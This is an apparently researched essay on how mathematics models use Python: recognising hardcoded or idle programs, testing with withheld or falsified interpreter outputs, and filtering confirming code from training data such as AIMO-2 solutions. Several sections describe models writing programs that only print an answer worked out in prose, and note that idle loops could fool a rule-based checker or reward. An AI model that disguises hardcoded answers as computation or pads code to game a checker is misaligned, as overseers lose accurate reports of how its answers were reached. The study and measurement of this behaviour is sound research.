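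*CoRT* offers the best evidence against a wholesale shift to trivial code or hardcoded answers. Such a shift would push the share of working programs towards 100%. In the first version of the *CoRT* model, that share stayed at around 78% during reinforcement learning, while code use increased. The model was evidently still writing programs that could fail, but this figure doesn't rule out a smaller shift.

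## How can a hardcoded answer be recognised from the code itself?

The usual training charts would not reveal a hardcoded answer, so someone has to examine the program itself. The three main ways to do this are to apply fixed rules to its text, change its inputs and run it again, or have another model read it.

Hardcoded answers also appear when no reward encourages them. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* describes a robot planning task in which a model had to rearrange blocks on three stacks. Asked for code, the model worked out the moves itself, put them in a list and wrote a loop that printed the list. A second instance of the same model, acting as a guide, recommended a search algorithm. The next program searched for a plan but ran out of time. The one after that used a more efficient search, and the guide accepted its answer.

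Asking GPT-4o for code did not help on these block puzzles. It solved 0.7% of them when given only the question and 0.4% when told to reason first and then answer in code. With the guide, it solved 48.2%. These results would be expected if the unguided programs mostly printed plans made in prose, but buggy programs would give the same results.

The wording of a prompt can determine which kind of program a model writes. In Chen and colleagues' example, GPT-4o had to make 24 from four numbers. On 100 puzzles of this kind, the model solved 88 with the prompt that had led it to write a search, and 11 with a prompt that asked for an analysis followed by code. But the first prompt's large advantage did not hold across the benchmark, where the two prompts averaged 69.9 and 69.6 over all 37 tasks.

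It is unclear how common the behaviour is. Both papers say only that it happens often. *R1-Code-Interpreter* repeats this but cites earlier work for it, and all three papers have the same lead author. Amonkar and colleagues, by contrast, found few hardcoded programs from the reasoning models they tested.

### Fixed rules

Chen and colleagues wrote a short script, the symbolic checker, to identify code that does too little. It parses a program without running it and can set three flags:

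- The search flag means that the program contains a `for` or `while` loop, or imports `itertools`, Python's library for permutations and combinations.
- The numeric flag means that it contains arithmetic.
- The symbolic flag means that it handles expressions as text, for example with `eval`.

The checker also gives the program a complexity score. Each arithmetic operation written in the program adds 0.25, however many times it runs. If the score is below 2.0, the checker adds a warning that the code may not be complex enough for the task.

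For the question about integers from 1 to 1000 divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5, `print(401)` sets no flags. The loop that tests every integer sets the search and numeric flags. So far the rules work, but so does this program:

```python
for n in range(1, 1001):
    n % 3 + n % 5
print(401)
```

The hardcoded program calculates some remainders, discards them and prints the constant. It sets the same two flags as the real counting loop, and the checker labels the program's loop "systematic search". It scores higher for arithmetic, 0.75 against 0.5, because it contains three operations and the counting loop contains two. The block-moving program that only printed a list would also set the search flag, because it printed the list with a loop.

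The rules can also mistake real computation for a hardcoded answer. `print(333 + 200 - 2*66)` gets 0.75 for its three operations and has no loop, so it may well trigger the warning. `print(pow(7, 999, 1000))` solves its entire problem by finding the remainder of 7⁹⁹⁹ divided by 1000. But it contains no loop or arithmetic symbol, so it sets no flags, just like the hardcoded `print(401)`.

Small differences in style can also affect the search flag. If a programmer compresses the counting loop into one line with `sum(... for n in range(1, 1001))`, the flag is not set, because Python does not parse that expression as a loop statement. The rule for `itertools` recognises `import itertools` but not `from itertools import permutations`. The successful program in Chen and colleagues' example begins with the second form, but it still sets the flag because it also contains loops.

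A stricter rule could trace the printed value back through the program. This would show that the idle loop has no effect on 401, although a model could get round the check by adding zero times the loop's result. The rule would also need to specify whether the formula 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 counts as hardcoded, since it contains only constants and Python's standard compiler reduces it to 401 before the program runs.

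Chen and colleagues used the checker only for advice. They trained a small model to guide GPT-4o, and gave this model the checker's summary before it decided whether to request another program. The full system averaged 86.4, compared with 77.3 without the checker. On the puzzle of making 24, it succeeded 93% of the time with the checker and 62% without it.

The benefit was less consistent on the three sets of mathematics problems, each with 100 questions:

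| Problems | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and probability | 93% | 84% |
| Geometry | 75% | 71% |
| Grade-school problems with large numbers | 77% | 79% |

Only the first gap is large enough to suggest a real effect. In robot planning, a similar checker raised GPT-4o's average success rate from 41.3% to 52.3%.

These comparisons suggest that the hint helps a guide obtain better programs, but they do not measure how often the checker is right about a program. The checker would also make a poor reward, because a model could raise its score by adding loops and arithmetic that do nothing.

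### Changing the inputs

Rather than judge the program by its appearance, a tester can raise the limit in it, run it again and see whether the output changes to the new correct answer. From 1 to 2000 there are 666 multiples of 3, 400 multiples of 5 and 133 multiples of 15, so the count of numbers divisible by 3 or 5 but not both should be 666 + 400 − 2 × 133 = 800.

| Program | Original output | Output with a limit of 2000 |
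|---|---|---|
| `print(401)` | 401 | 401 |
| Idle loop, then `print(401)` | 401 | 401 |
| `print(333 + 200 - 2*66)` | 401 | 401 |
| `print(sum(range(1, 1001)))` | 500500 | 2001000 |
| Counting loop | 401 | 800 |

The idle loop no longer helps, but the tester must rerun the same program. If the tester gives the model the new question instead, the model could work out 800 in prose and write a new program that just prints it.

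Finding the right number to change takes some care. The counting loop contains 1001, not 1000, because Python's `range` stops one short of its upper bound. A script that replaced every 1000 with 2000 would leave the loop unchanged, get 401 again and classify a genuine program as hardcoded. One solution is to require the model to write a function that takes the limit as an input, so the tester can call it with 2000.

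The tester also has to decide what counts as passing. If any change in the output is enough, the irrelevant sum passes. Requiring an output of 800 would exclude it, but then someone has to know the answer to the changed question.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, compared programs with one another, so they didn't need known answers. They wanted to estimate whether generated code is reliable, not to find hardcoded answers. Most of their experiments used programming problems, but they also tested the method on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set.

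For each of these problems, a model wrote several candidate programs. The software changed the explicit numbers in the code, within set ranges, ran the programs, and recorded which ones gave the most common output for each set of values. It then estimated each program's reliability with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from fallible annotators. Because this method estimates separate error rates for each program, it can do better than a simple vote when wrong programs agree on some inputs. If no program reached a reliability of 0.95, the system used an answer the model had given directly, without code.

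Accuracy rose from 90.28% to 92.96% with a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and from 75.16% to 78.85% with an 8-billion-parameter general model. About 95% of the programs the system accepted were reliable, but it accepted only 53% of all reliable programs. The baseline always used code, so some of the gain may have come from the direct answers rather than better program selection.

The same kind of comparison should expose a single hardcoded answer. If nine programs count the integers and a tenth prints 401, the nine will return 800 when the limit is changed to 2000, but the tenth will still print 401. The comparison is likely to fail if most of the programs print the same constant, because they will agree with one another whatever the limit. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their system, which can accept a wrong program when many candidates share a bug that the altered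 inputs don't reveal.

A test that changes numbers in the code, rather than in the question, can also miss a hardcoded answer. In `answer = 401`, the only number is the answer itself. If the test changes it to 500, the program prints 500 and appears to respond to its input. A test for hardcoding therefore has to identify which numbers came from the question.

#### Where changed inputs mislead

Numbers that the model derived by sound reasoning are a more serious problem. The formula in the table still gives 401 when the limit changes, because the model worked out 333, 200 and 66 before writing the program and nothing in the code connects them to the limit. This formula could arguably be treated like a hardcoded answer, since most of the reasoning took place in the prose, but the same problem affects programs that do most of the problem-solving.

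To solve 17x + 23y = 3284 in non-negative integers, a model can reason that x is at most 193 and y at most 142, then write a program that tries every pair within those bounds. The program does a real search and finds all eight solutions, but its bounds are correct only for this equation. If a tester changes 3284 to 6568 and leaves the bounds alone, the program finds none, because even the largest pair gives only 17 × 193 + 23 × 142 = 6547. The new equation does have solutions, since doubling any of the original eight produces one.

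Other problems have no natural number to vary. The smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways is 1729. Asking for three different ways gives a much harder problem, with the answer 87,539,319, and a program that correctly computes the original answer might run out of time on it. Changed values can also make a question meaningless, as when a problem about six children sharing 24 marbles equally is changed to seven children.

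A changed output is therefore good evidence that the program computes something from the altered value, provided that the value came from the question. An unchanged output is weaker evidence of hardcoding, especially in competition mathematics, where much of the work is often simplifying the problem before calculating anything.

### A model as judge

A language model can read a program together with the text before it and check whether the printed number had already appeared in the prose. Moshkov and colleagues used this kind of grader to sort code in mathematics solutions. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to describe how 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, behaved on 86 open-ended everyday tasks. The tasks covered subjects such as travel, household matters and business, not mathematics.

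For each run in which a model executed code, the judge chose the main role of that code from five labels:

- **Primary calculation:** the code produces results that the answer uses.
- **Verification:** it checks a result that the model obtained in another way.
- **Artifact generation:** it makes something for the user, such as a chart.
- **Environment inspection:** it examines files or installed software.
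- **Text rendering or placeholder:** it only prints supplied text or values, or does something trivial.

By these definitions, the bare comment, `print("checking")` and `print(401)` belong under the last label. So does the idle loop, if the judge notices that nothing uses its result. The counting loop is verification when the prose has already reached 401. The irrelevant sum has no obvious label, because it is a real calculation but the answer does not use its result.

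The judge gave each run only one label, and meaningful calculation took priority over incidental printing. A run with one useful calculation and five programs that printed fixed text would therefore count as calculation. This is reasonable for describing a model's general habits, but the frequency of the last label understates how many trivial programs the models wrote.

Song and colleagues chart how often each label occurred for all 18 models but give no numbers for text rendering. Their tables give only loose bounds on its frequency. Averaged over 14 of the models, 56.5% of the runs that executed code used it mainly for calculation, which leaves 43.5% for the other four roles combined. For two of Google's Gemma 4 models, verification was the rarest role, at 0.4% and 0.6% of all the judge's labels, including those for runs without code, so text rendering was at least that common in both.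 These figures don't give a rate for mathematics, where models have different reasons to run code.

When the same 14 models answered a questionnaire about their usual behaviour, 83.6% of the responses named calculation as the main role of their code, compared with the 56.5% that the judge observed.

The judge's accuracy on this question is uncertain. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 83.5% of cases, but that figure covers 23 aspects of behaviour. The annotators read only 17 runs, some of which may not have used code, so they supplied at most 17 majority labels for the role of code. That is too few to show how reliably the judge recognises one label out of five. A comment such as "brute-force check" above a program that prints 401 might also mislead a judge that reads comments.

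### Genuine code that the answer may not use

Suppose the model has already reached 401 in its prose and then writes the counting loop. The loop sets two of the symbolic checker's flags and returns 800 when the limit is raised to 2000, and a judge would recognise it as a real check. But the model might still have answered 401 whatever the interpreter returned.

The surrounding text sometimes shows that a model ignored its program, as in the example from Xu and colleagues where the final answer contradicted the output. When the prose and the output agree, a solution that relied on the program can look the same as one that ignored it. The way to tell them apart is to alter or withhold the output and see whether the answer changes.

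## How can one test whether running the code changed the answer?

There are four main ways to rerun a solution with something changed and compare the final answers. Each test in the table keeps more of the original solution fixed than the one above it, so a different answer has fewer possible explanations.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Use on Python in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the tool | The model solves the whole problem again with no interpreter | Yes |
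| Answer before the call | The model has to answer just before the code runs | Apparently none |
| Execution withheld | The code stays, but no result comes back | Partial |
| False observation | A wrong result comes back in place of the right one | Yes, mostly in arithmetic |

Comparing how often the answer is correct with and without the tool measures the tool's contribution. Giving the model a false observation tests only whether the output influenced the answer, for better or worse.

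### When the text and the output disagree

Finished solutions already give some evidence, because a model's reasoning and its program sometimes reach different results. Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by mathematics models that write Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the program's output, and the model kept to its reasoning in more than half of those conflicts.

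Their "Tool Ignored" category covers wrong solutions where the code returned the right result, such as the one where the program gave 17 and the model answered 18. To find them, the judge read each wrong solution alongside the reference answer. Because the audit didn't alter the solutions, it can detect an ignored output only when that output conflicts with the model's answer. The category also leaves out cases where a model rightly ignored a wrong output, since it covers only wrong solutions.

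Xu and colleagues then tried to change how models treat the outputs of their code. Their software calculated how confident the model had been while writing each program. If the confidence was above a threshold, the software inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserted one telling the model to reconsider. Average accuracy across eight models rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. This suggests that the models had been ignoring useful outputs, although some of the gain may have come from the prompts to reconsider. Accuracy fell when they set the threshold so low that the model always trusted its code.

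### Running the model with and without the tool

If a model reaches the answer 401 just as often without an interpreter as with one, its code contributes little on that problem. One attempt with the interpreter and one without are not enough to establish this, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

The clearest case of code that contributes to the answer comes from logic puzzles. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) wanted out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, meaning problems unlike anything in a model's training data. Their puzzles use a hidden formula that adds up many terms and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. It has to cancel out the known terms and then name the three variables, out of twelve, that make up the next term. A random guess has a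 1 in 220 chance of being right.

Without a tool, the frontier model Sol 5.6 solved all ten puzzles that had 15 known terms, and Opus 4.8 solved six. On puzzles with 255 known terms, Sol solved 1 of 100 without a tool, and Opus solved none. When they could run code, Sol solved 44 of the 46 long puzzles it completed, and Opus solved 49 of 50. Nearly all the correct answers on the long puzzles depended on code, but code could not have raised Sol's score on the short ones. Whether a program helps depends on the model and the size of the problem as well as on the program.

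In ordinary mathematics the comparison is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues ran their trained model with and without code on two years of AIME problems and a set of Olympiad-level problems, and measured the share it solved at least once in k attempts. Taking away the interpreter lowered this share sharply. They concluded that code extends what a model can solve, but also noted that the trained model had come to depend on running code and struggled to adapt without it. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the model's training rather than a real need for the interpreter.

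Averages can also hide large differences between topics. Bai and colleagues found that code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, where the hard part is usually setting up the problem. On easy problems, code may not help at all. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) suggests that models now do grade-school arithmetic so reliably in prose that an interpreter no longer helps. The divisibility problem is probably easy enough for the same to apply.

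### Asking for the answer just before the call

Comparing solutions written with and without code changes the whole solution, including the reasoning that led to the program. A researcher can keep that reasoning by stopping the model just before the code runs and asking for its final answer. Suppose the correct answer is 401. If the model already gives 401, the output cannot improve the answer. If it gives 467 and then answers 401 after the code runs, the output may have corrected it.

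A forced answer shows what the model could produce at that point, even if it had not yet worked the answer out, so the result needs careful interpretation. Suppose the prose had stopped at 333 + 200 − 2 × 66. Most models could finish that sum when asked, so the forced answer before the call would be 401, even though the solution had left the last step to the interpreter. By this test, running the code would not have changed the answer, which is arguably the right conclusion for a program that only adds three numbers.

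A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the model writes more text after the call and might have noticed its mistake there whatever the interpreter returned. TACO, a training method, uses a pre-call answer as part of a reward. Tests that compare a finished model's answers before and after the call come from image reasoning, and nobody appears to have published one for Python use in mathematics.

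### Keeping the code but withholding its output

In the next test, the model writes its program but receives no result. For the counting loop, the answer would probably remain 401, because the prose already gave it. A model that needed to run the loop to get the count would have to trace it by hand or guess.

In an early test of this kind, Gao and colleagues ran PAL without an interpreter, but the model had no separate prose solution to fall back on.

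Koplow and colleagues asked whether tools help because the code runs or only because writing and revising a program improves reasoning. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, that had just used code to solve a puzzle with 31 known terms. The models kept the whole record, including the successful program and its output. They then received new data for the next term and could make one prediction and three revisions, but could no longer run code.

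Over 500 trials per model, the smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% on the first prediction to 0% after the revisions. The larger model stayed at 0.4%. Guessing would give about 0.45%, so neither model beat chance without running the code, even with a working program and several chances to revise. In a separate experiment with 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its code.

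This is strong evidence that execution mattered, but on a task that the models could not do without running code. The test also differs slightly from blanking out a result in a finished solution, because the retained output came from the previous puzzle and the models could no longer run code on the new data.

Withholding a result can also make a tool look more necessary than it is. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models grade-school problems with distracting text added. The tool was a calculator, not Python. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary reasoning and three other conditions.

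| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning in prose | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call format, but no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls that return only a placeholder | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Models scored 21 to 28 percentage points higher with the calculator's results than with the placeholder, but 14 to 33 points lower than when they reasoned without a calculator. Both comparisons are correct. The placeholder leaves a model partway through a procedure that depends on results it never gets, so the first comparison doesn't show how the model would have done without a tool.

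GPT-4.1-mini was right with the calculator and wrong with the placeholder in 780 cases. In 744 of these (95.4%), it also got the answer right by reasoning in prose. The figures for the two Qwen models were 89.6% and 94.0%. A wrong answer after a withheld result therefore shows that the model relied on the tool in that solution, but not that it needed the tool to solve the problem.

### Replacing the observation with a false one

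A false observation avoids the missing-result problem, because the model still gets an output of the usual form. Suppose the prose has reached 401 and the counting loop also returns 401, but the researcher changes the returned text to 411 before the model sees it. The model might respond in several ways:

- It answers 411. The output decided the answer.
- It answers 401 and says nothing about the discrepancy. It may have ignored the output, or it may have recognised the error without saying so.
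- It points out the conflict, recounts and answers 401. The output affected the reasoning, and the model was right to reject it.
- It answers something else, such as 467. The false value disrupted the solution, although the model did not copy it.

An answer of 411 shows that the output influenced the model, but not that the real output contributed anything. With the real output, the model would have answered 401, which it already had, so the interpreter could only have made the answer worse in that solution.

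An unchanged 401 is easier to interpret if the test is also run in reverse, with a solution whose prose wrongly reaches 467 and whose program returns the correct 401. A model that rejects the false 411 but accepts this correction is weighing the evidence, while one that keeps its own number both times is probably ignoring its code. Xu and colleagues' Tool Ignored cases are naturally occurring examples of the reversed test.

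The choice of false value also matters. *Tools Fail* (2024) describes an early version of the test, in which a "broken calculator" could replace the correct result 25 with 21, 205 or −25. The same kinds of change would turn 401 into 411, 4010 or −401. The last two can't be a count of integers between 1 and 1000, so a model could reject them without checking anything else.

#### Models that trust false results

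In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a code executor. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, including long divisions, logarithms and powers. After each successful run, their software changed every number in the output by 1% to 100%, and in half the problems it also reversed the sign. A change from 401 to 411 is about 2.5%, near the lower end of this range.

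On average, the models gave the false number as their answer 35.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also calculated this rate for only the problems that the model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts. This override rate was 33.5%. The models differed greatly, from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, even though each solved about 93% of the problems unaided. When the false result had the right sign, the models adopted it about half the time, even on problems they could solve.

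The adoption rate was still 24.5% when the error was increased to between 101% and 10,000%. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, the override rate was 21.4%. These experiments directly test code execution in mathematics, but their problems require much less reasoning than competition questions.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will adopt a false output. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted the false number, they still mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. A judge reading only that reasoning might well conclude that the model had caught the error.

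The false value also has to come from the interpreter. For six of the models, adoption was 40.2% when the interpreter returned the false value, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the question. The conditions also differed in whether the model could run code, so the source of the value may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who pastes a false result into the prompt could badly underestimate how much a model relies on its interpreter.

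Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that models often kept to their own reasoning. One plausible reason is that a competition problem usually takes a lot of reasoning before any code runs, so the model may already have an answer by then, whereas it would probably call the tool immediately for a logarithm to three decimal places. The two groups also tested different models, and the Tool Ignored figures cover only wrong answers.

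#### Telling rejection from neglect

A smaller experiment shows that models can reject false tool results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, along with mathematical tools such as an equation solver. They falsified at most one tool result per problem. With no instruction to check, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the software made the models reconsider before submitting, both got every altered problem right.

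Those successful runs differed from runs in which the models ignored the tool, but the difference shows in the transcripts, not in the final answers. After the false result, the models made a different tool call in 39 of the 55 runs, repeated the same call in 11, and made no further call in only 5. In one case, the solver returned a single root, 8, for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Haiku noted that a quadratic usually has two solutions, factored the expression and answered 3 and 8.

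Repeating the call worked because the software falsified only one result, so the second call returned the true value. Yang and colleagues instead altered the output after every successful run, and an instruction to verify conflicting results lowered adoption of the altered output only from 40.2% to 30.4%. Haiku and Sonnet also recovered more easily because, as Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge, the test problems were simple enough to recompute without the tool.

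### More detailed tests from image reasoning

The most developed of these tests are for models that answer questions about pictures. Some of these models write Python to crop or enlarge an image or to do a calculation, and others call a ready-made cropping tool.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two models that write code, Thyme and the final version of DeepEyesV2. In their opening example, a visual case of code that contributes nothing, an agent's program reloads a photograph and displays it unchanged, and a model without tools answers the same question correctly.

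Guo and colleagues compared each model with the same model under a prompt that forbade code, and with a separate model trained on data from the same pool but without examples of tool use.

At least one of the two references also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. Having two references makes an overlap more likely, so it is more informative to compare the same model's answers with and without tools. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answer was right both with and without tools in 52.3% of cases and wrong both ways in 29.0%. It was right only with tools in 9.3% of cases and only without them in 9.4%. Some differences in both directions could appear even with a useless tool if answers vary between runs.

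Both models therefore made most of their calls on problems they could already solve. On the visual mathematics and logic problems, however, DeepEyesV2 was right both with and without the call in only 39.8% of cases. The corrections (11.4%) and new errors (11.6%) almost cancelled out there too.

Guo and colleagues also had a judge model assign each solution that used a tool to one of four roles:

- **Redundant confirmation:** the output repeats what the model had already concluded.
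- **Genuine contribution:** the output supplies new and correct information that the model uses.
- **Failed or non-contributory:** the output is unusable.
- **Misuse or other:** the model uses the output wrongly, or the case fits no other role.

On the mathematics and logic problems, the judge labelled 47.7% of DeepEyesV2's solutions as redundant confirmation and 40.4% as genuine contribution. But across all tasks, the model could solve 59.7% of the "genuine contribution" problems without tools. A judge can recognise that an output was new and that the model used it, but finding out whether the model would have failed without the tool requires a run without it.

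A further test kept the code in finished solutions but blanked out its results before the model answered. DeepEyesV2's scores on six sets of visual mathematics and logic problems fell by 0.1 to 4.2 points. This is the closest published test to withholding Python results in ordinary code-integrated mathematics, and it suggests that the results helped this model slightly.

#### Measuring the effect of a single observation

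In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. They intervened at three levels. At the policy level, they compared each model with and without tools. At the trajectory level, they replaced every crop in a solution with one from a random part of the same image. At the step level, they replaced a single crop and left everything before it unchanged.

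On a test of finding small details in large images, DeepEyes's accuracy barely changed when every crop was replaced with a random one, going from 83.3% to 83.8%. The accuracy of Mini-o3, another image model, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. That drop overstates how much information the crops provided, because Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops and reached its limit on tool calls in 84.8% of the altered runs. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

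The step-level test avoids this chain of reactions. Just before a call, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. They subtract the probability of the strongest wrong answer from that of the correct one, which gives a gap g between −1 and 1. They read the gap again after the real crop and after an irrelevant one. The visual evidence gain is

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_irrelevant − g_before) = g_real − g_irrelevant

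The starting gap and any effect of making the call itself cancel out. The table gives the average changes, and its last column shows how often the gap was above 0.95 before the call.

| Model | Change after real crop | Change after irrelevant crop | VEG | Already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 64% |

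The DeepEyes figures show that a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of a crop. The model moved a long way towards the correct answer after a call, but it moved almost as far when the crop was irrelevant. Such a comparison would have put the crop's effect at nearly eight times its measured size.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain from a crop was near zero when the model was already confident and 0.55 otherwise, but it often requested crops when it was already confident. Wang and colleagues call a solution "Calling Without Looking" if the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call or no crop produced a gain of at least 0.01. 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's solutions and 72.8% of DeepEyes's met this definition. Across the models, about 58% of such solutions had already committed to the final answer in the text before the call.

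The same measurement should be possible for Python. Suppose the gap between 401 and the strongest competing answer is 0.3 before the call, 0.9 after the true output and 0.5 after an irrelevant one. The effect of the output is then 0.4, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 0.6. Using 411 as the replacement would measure something different, because a false number can push the model towards a wrong answer, while an irrelevant crop mostly just lacks information.

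Mathematics answers are rarely multiple choice, but Wang and colleagues also have a version for open-ended questions. It uses the probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, which many commercial systems do not provide. They tested only cropping and do not claim that their results hold for other tools. Nobody appears to have published this step-level measurement for a mathematics model that writes Python.

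## Should solutions whose code only confirms the answer be removed from training data?

A model trained on example solutions also learns how they use code, including writing programs that only repeat what the prose has already worked out. Moshkov and colleagues removed most such solutions from the first training set they built for a mathematics competition. They stopped removing them from later, larger sets because the same filters then lowered performance, though they published no figures for that comparison. Together with the other evidence, this supports removing code that could never have exposed an error, but not every program that checks an answer.

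### From 1.2 million solutions to 15,000

The competition was the second Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO-2), which set 50 unpublished problems of national-competition difficulty. Moshkov and colleagues won by solving 34 of them. To train their model, they needed long, careful solutions that included running Python code, but two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did not produce any when prompted. The team suspected that heavy training on reasoning tasks had left these models unable to depart from their usual format.

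They turned to LIMO-Qwen-32B, a general model that had learned long reasoning from a small set of examples and still followed instructions well. They prompted it to write Python for every step that needed a complex calculation. It wrote some code for about half of the problems, and the team then generated 1.2 million solutions.

Much of this code added little. In one solution, the model notes that 5 and 13 are both prime, so their greatest common divisor should be 1, and then runs a program to compute it "just to be thorough". The team wanted programs that offered a shortcut, such as an exhaustive search that nobody could do by hand.

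A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled each program as a novel calculation or a verification, and as trivial, moderate or significant. The team kept a solution if at least one program was both novel and significant, or if more than half were novel and moderate. They also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer, no code, or more than two programs. With at most two programs per solution, the rule comes down to a few cases:

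| Programs in the solution | Kept? |
|---|---|
| One, novel and significant | Yes |
| One, novel and moderate | Yes |
| Two, both novel and moderate | Yes |
| One novel and significant, one verification | Yes |
| One novel and moderate, one verification | No |
| Verification only | No |

The rule therefore allowed some confirming code. If a solution had two programs and one was a redundant check, the rule kept the solution when the other program did something practically impossible by hand. It removed the solution when the other program did something only tedious by hand, because one program out of two is not more than half.

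About 15,000 solutions, or one in 80, remained after filtering. This does not show how common confirming code was, because the team does not report how many solutions each filter removed, and many may have been removed for wrong answers or missing code.

The judge was also instructed to choose "verification" whenever it was unsure. This bias towards rejection makes sense for a small set that has to be clean, but it probably made the filter discard some useful programs.

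### Why the filters stopped helping

Moshkov and colleagues then trained QwQ-32B on the 15,000 solutions and used it to generate 700,000 new ones. Removing wrong answers and solutions without code left 260,000. They left out the novelty and significance filters at this stage because they found that the filters degraded performance. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on QwQ-32B's solutions and used it for a last round of generation, which brought the set to 1.7 million.

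This result is weaker evidence for keeping code that only confirms the answer than it may appear, because the team dropped two filters at once. The significance filter also removes easy original calculations, and losing those could have caused the harm. The team did not cleanly test the first stage either. It reports a large improvement from training on the filtered solutions, but it compares against a model that reasoned only in prose, not one trained on unfiltered code.

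They give no reason for the reversal. One plausible explanation is that the first set and the later ones served different purposes. The first was used to get a model that wrote no code into the habit of writing it, and a few thousand clear examples may be enough for that. The image model in *DeepEyesV2* also needed a cold start before it used code reliably. The later sets were used to teach the model to solve many kinds of problem, so each discarded solution was a larger loss.

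A second explanation is that the filter had less to remove. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 30% of good solutions and wrongly accepts 10% of poor ones. If only 5% of the solutions are good, filtering raises that share to 27%. If 60% are already good, because the model has learned from filtered examples, filtering raises the share to 91% but discards more than half of the data, including 180 good solutions in every thousand solutions. These numbers are invented, but a judge with the same error rates in both rounds can easily be worth using in the first and not in the second.

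The filters may also have distorted the mix of problems. A rule that selects for exhaustive search will tend to retain counting problems and drop geometry problems, where Bai and colleagues found that code helps little. A model trained on what remains might learn to use brute force too often.

The last possibility is that the checks themselves were useful to learn from. Nothing in the AIMO-2 results separates this from the other three.

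Both kinds of data produced strong models. The winning entry used only the 15,000 filtered solutions for its training with code, while the models that the team later released learned from the 1.7 million. On 256 competition problems, with a majority vote over 64 attempts, using code raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter released model from 62.9% to 74.6% after the first round of training. The two smaller models gained 9 to 10 points. These models evidently benefited from an interpreter despite the confirming code in their training data, although a filtered set of the same size might have worked better.

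### What a confirming program costs

The main argument against code that only confirms the answer is that interpreter calls take time and are limited. In *ToRL*, Li and colleagues found that a training step took an average of 118 seconds with no interpreter calls, 237 seconds when each response could make one, and 288 seconds when it could make two. The main runs allowed one call per response, so a model that used it to check a finished answer could not run code for a calculation that it could not do in prose.

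The AIMO-2 entry had similar limits. It had five hours in total, and each solution could run at most six programs, for up to two seconds each. Before the competition, Moshkov and colleagues averaged the weights of their code-writing model with those of its prose-only predecessor, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

| Model | Majority vote of 16 | Tokens per solution | Programs per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
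| Prose only | 62.9% | 11,203 | – |
| With code | 66.8% | 15,834 | 2.73 |
| Average of the two | 69.1% | 12,489 | 0.85 |

The averaged model ran less than a third as many programs and still scored higher, so many of the dropped programs were probably unnecessary. But averaging the weights also changed how the model reasoned in prose, and the team does not report which kinds of program the model stopped writing.

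Using code can hurt small models more than large ones. The released 1.5-billion-parameter model left 40% of its solutions unfinished when it used code, compared with 2% in prose. Its average score on the 2024 AIME was 52.0% with code and 61.6% without. The 14-billion-parameter model left only 4% of its solutions with code unfinished, and it scored 76.3% both with and without code. Moshkov and colleagues think that smaller models are less consistent in using tools effectively. Their training data contained confirming code, but they did not test whether it contributed to the unfinished solutions.

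### What a check can gain

A check is worth more when the prose is likely to be wrong. Let e be the probability that the answer in the prose is wrong, d the probability that the program then exposes the error, and u the probability that the model goes on to correct it. A buggy check can also make the model abandon a correct answer, with probability b. The check then changes expected accuracy by

e × d × u − (1 − e) × b

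If e is 20%, d is 90%, u is 50% and b is 2%, the gain is 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 percentage points.

The formula distinguishes between programs that are all labeled "verification". For the greatest common divisor of 5 and 13, e is practically zero, so the program can add practically nothing. For a hardcoded answer such as `print(401)`, d is zero because the program only prints the answer from the prose. For the loop that counts the integers divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5, d is close to 1 because the loop doesn't rely on the formula in the prose.

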